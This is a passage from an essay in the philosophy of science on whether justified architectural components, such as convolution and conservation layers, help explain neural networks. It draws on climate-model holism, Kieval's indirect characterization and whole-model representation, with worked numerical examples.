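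The curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier, provide stronger evidence that such explanations can be right. Olah and colleagues traced how simple line detectors in the early layers combine into curve detectors, in a circuit with about 50,000 parameters. One of them then tested this account by using it to set the weights of a new network by hand. This network responded to test images in much the same way as the trained one, which probably would not have happened if the explanation had been vague or badly mistaken.

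However, a justified component, convolution, made this explanation shorter. InceptionV1's convolutional layers use the same weights at every position, so explaining one curve filter covers the whole image. Without shared weights, a map of 28 by 28 positions could contain 784 different curve detectors, and researchers would have to check each one.

Kästner and Crook accept a role for design of this kind. They point out that an architecture limits the structures that can emerge and the experiments that researchers can run, and that developers can build models that are easier to study. They also expect findings to transfer between models as developers settle on similar architectures. But that transfer depends on similarity, so a shared layer that nobody has justified would support it just as well.

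### When the parts interact

Even if we understand every part of a model, we may still not understand the whole. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that global climate models are so complex that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to separate the contributions of their parts. The modules affect one another continually while the model runs, so its behaviour is not a combination of results that each module produced separately.

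A simple feedback calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose that a rise in carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.2 degrees if nothing else changed. Each degree of warming also adds 0.4 degrees through water vapour and 0.3 degrees through clouds. The total warming $T$ must then satisfy

$$T = 1.2 + 0.4T + 0.3T,$$

so $T = 4$. With water vapour alone the answer would be 2 degrees, and with clouds alone about 1.7. Separately, the two feedbacks add 0.8 and 0.5 degrees, but together they add 2.8. More than half of the extra warming comes from the combination, and we cannot assign it to either feedback by itself.

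This model is still easy to understand because the interaction can be written on one line. The objection is much stronger for a model with hundreds of interactions that nobody can write down so briefly, such as a large language model, where attention layers, skip connections and normalisation steps all interact.

Tuning makes the problem worse. Lenhard (2018), in *Holism or the Erosion of Modularity*, argues that the separation between modules tends to break down as people build and adjust a complex simulation. Suppose the cloud module lets through 2 units too much sunlight, and modellers have tuned the haze module to block 2 units too much, so the total is correct. If someone now installs a perfect cloud module, the total will be 2 units too low, and anyone relying on a simple replacement test will attribute the error to the new cloud module when it comes from the haze module.

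Neural networks are an extreme case of tuning, because gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to reduce a single loss. One layer can easily learn to compensate for another. Replacing a layer in a trained network may therefore make the network worse, even if the new layer is better justified.

O'Loughlin and colleagues concede that climate models have this kind of "fuzzy modularity" and that a complete explanation may be out of reach. They reply that component-level understanding comes in degrees, and that scientists have repeatedly used it to find and correct errors. In the ice-age simulation, scientists did not have to understand every interaction in CESM2 to learn that one scheme was causing the instability. O'Loughlin and colleagues also allow that understanding how components interact might be a further kind of understanding, which their three kinds leave out.

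This reply convincingly answers the claim that nobody can diagnose a complex model. It is weaker evidence of how often a diagnosis succeeds, because researchers are more likely to publish an error they have traced than one they have given up on. In *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, O'Loughlin (2023) proposes that scientists state in advance which errors they expect and keep a record of known ones. Such a record could also show how often their first suspicion was right. In a later paper, *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science* (2026), O'Loughlin accepts that the explanations will always be incomplete. He argues that their value lies in answering more questions about what would happen if a component were different.

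Shift equivariance and the bound on doubly stochastic mixing are two formally justified properties that avoid the problem, because they hold for a whole chain of layers as well as for each layer. These exceptions are fairly modest, since neither property determines what the network learns.

### Architecture as evidence about the world

A scientist who uses a network to study proteins or storms wants to know whether it has learned something real about them. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, compares such networks with highly idealised toy models, which scientists learn from even though they hardly resemble what they represent. In a well-known model of segregation, for example, coins on a chequerboard stand for families and move when too few of their neighbours are of the same kind. The model shows how mild preferences can divide a city. Duede (2023), in *The Representational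 Status of Deep Learning Models*, also concludes that networks are best understood as highly idealised models.

In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval thinks that the comparison leaves out how people use toy models. Someone who uses the chequerboard knows that a coin stands for a household and a square for a home, so they can learn about the city by reasoning about the board. Nobody knows what a particular weight in a weather network stands for. A scientist who uses the network accepts its prediction without reasoning about its parts.

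Kieval uses an account by Khalifa, Millson and Risjord of what justifies an inference from a model to the world. On this account, scientists need, among other things, suitable measurements, acceptable idealisations and a characterization, which is an interpretation of the model's elements. Kieval grants that people who train networks can meet several of these conditions, but says they generally lack a characterization. If a characterization is essential, networks do not represent anything in the scientific sense. Without that requirement, any device that makes useful predictions would count as a representation, and the word would lose most of its meaning.

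He calls his solution indirect characterization. A designer who cannot say what the weights mean can still use knowledge of the subject to restrict what the network can learn. If those restrictions fit the subject, they give the designer some reason to believe the trained network tracks real structure, even though its internal representations remain inaccessible. This warrant is defeasible, meaning further evidence can overturn it. A generic architecture applied without regard to the subject provides less warrant.

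A rough calculation shows why this could work. Suppose that 100 possible functions fit the training data equally well, that 10 of them track real structure, and that training is equally likely to settle on any of the 100. The chance of getting a function that tracks real structure is 10%. If the designer builds in a conservation law that the real system obeys, the law keeps all 10 of these functions but might rule out 60 of the other 90. The chance would then rise to 10 in 40, or 25%. If the real system did not obey the law, the restriction might rule out the functions that track real structure instead, so the argument depends on the designer's knowledge being right.

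How much a component's justification helps explain a model also depends on how many bad functions the component rules out. A convolutional network that recognises cows by the grass under their feet is just as shift-equivariant as one that recognises the animals. Equivariance was a sensible choice for this task, but it gives no reason to believe that the network has learned to recognise cows rather than grass.

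Kieval uses AlphaFold 2 as an example and says that its modified attention layers require estimated distances to obey the triangle inequality. The triangle updates do not guarantee this, but they may make consistent distances easier to learn, which would give some justification for using them. Good performance doesn't always require a well-motivated restriction, since AlphaFold 3 performs well without built-in equivariance.

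Generic networks can still predict fairly well. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart describes weather networks that Weyn and colleagues built in 2021 using almost no scientific knowledge about the weather. The networks' forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading physical model. But Beisbart doubts that such networks help people understand why the weather behaves as it does, because they would have to contain an explanation, and scientists typically cannot tell whether they do. His analysis supports Kieval's doubts about generic networks, but it does not show that specialised ones do better, because it deliberately leaves out architectures designed for a specific problem.

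Kieval's argument also has a gap. He says that a generic architecture gives weaker warrant, but concludes that networks represent their subjects *only* if theory has shaped their design. If warrant comes in degrees, enough evidence of another kind should make up for a generic design. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argued that a model's opacity is less of an obstacle to understanding than a lack of evidence connecting the model to its subject. On her view, a well-chosen architecture could be part of that evidence, but good experiments could be enough on their own.

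Kieval also objects that post hoc and mechanistic methods explain the network instead of the phenomenon. This objection is fair if the aim is to understand storms, because a forecasting network may rely on sea temperature without showing that sea temperature causes the rain. But it does not apply to Kästner and Crook's work on CLIP, which aims to explain the network itself.

### Representation by the whole model

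In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) present the most direct challenge to the need for meaningful parts. They call a model elementwise representational if each of its variables, relations and parameters stands for something in the world. They accept that neural networks are generally not like this, but argue that scientists can still learn from a network if they treat it as representing its subject only as a whole.

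They illustrate this with grades in Portuguese schools, on a scale from 0 to 20. A linear model predicts a student's maths grade as

$$10.46 + 0.77 \times (\text{Portuguese grade} - 12.55),$$

where 12.55 is the average Portuguese grade. Each number has a meaning. For example, a student who is one mark better in Portuguese tends to be 0.77 marks better in maths. A three-layer neural network that uses all the available facts about the students lowers the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, partly because it has more information. But a large weight in its first layer can raise the prediction, lower it or make no difference, depending on the other weights.

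The whole network still has a clear meaning because of how people trained it. The number that minimises the average squared error for a group of students is their mean grade. The best possible network under this loss therefore returns the average maths grade for students with the given characteristics. In symbols, if $X$ holds all the facts about a student and $Y$ is the maths grade, it computes $m(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$. To find how maths grades vary with the Portuguese grade $X_p$ alone, one averages its predictions over students who share that grade:

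$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p] = \mathbb{E}[m(X) \mid X_p].$$

If four students have 12 in Portuguese and the network predicts maths grades of 9, 10, 11 and 14 for them, the estimate for a Portuguese grade of 12 is the average of those predictions, 11. Calculating it doesn't require knowing what any of the network's weights mean.

This argument still relies on a formal derivation, but of the loss function instead of the layers. If the designer had trained the network on absolute errors, the best prediction would be the median instead of the mean. For three similar students with grades of 8, 10 and 15, the median is 10 and the mean is 11, so a scientist who misunderstood the loss would misinterpret the model.

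Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has limits. The network must come close to the best possible predictor, and the results show associations, not causes. In the example, the estimates were reliable for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 but uncertain outside that range, where there were few students. The error bars that allow for mistakes in the network also assume that training finds the best predictor on average, which nobody can test.

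*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) builds on this account and argues that an explanation can be useful to science even if it only approximates the model. Its case study is work by Klein and colleagues on networks that examine pancreas tissue for signs of type 2 diabetes. Post hoc methods showed that the best network relied more on nerve tissue and two less-studied cell types than on the insulin-producing cells that researchers usually focus on. The explanations also drew attention to fat cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the tissue directly and found that the clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

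The statistical test of the tissue supports this finding whether or not the explanation was faithful to the network. The case therefore gives good reason to use post hoc methods as a source of hypotheses, but it doesn't show that they explain the network correctly. Oh himself cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that popular methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer a network's behaviour. He also admits that he relies on one case study and has no measurable standard for how approximate an explanation may be.

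The tissue finding didn't need justified components, and the grade estimates don't need them where data are plentiful. Justified components matter more when scientists want to go beyond their data, as they must to predict a warmer climate. O'Loughlin and colleagues report a test of this kind of prediction from an early version of Beucler and colleagues' conservation experiment. When the climate was 4 degrees warmer than in the baseline test, the unconstrained network's average violation of the conservation laws rose from 458 to about 300,000 W² m⁻⁴, with enormous variation between samples. The violations of the network with conservation layers stayed at the level of rounding error.

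The proof guaranteed that result because it holds for every input, whereas averaging the network's predictions over the original climate could not have guaranteed it. However, a network with a penalty in its loss function also predicted the warmer climate better than the unconstrained network, so that improvement did not require built-in conservation.
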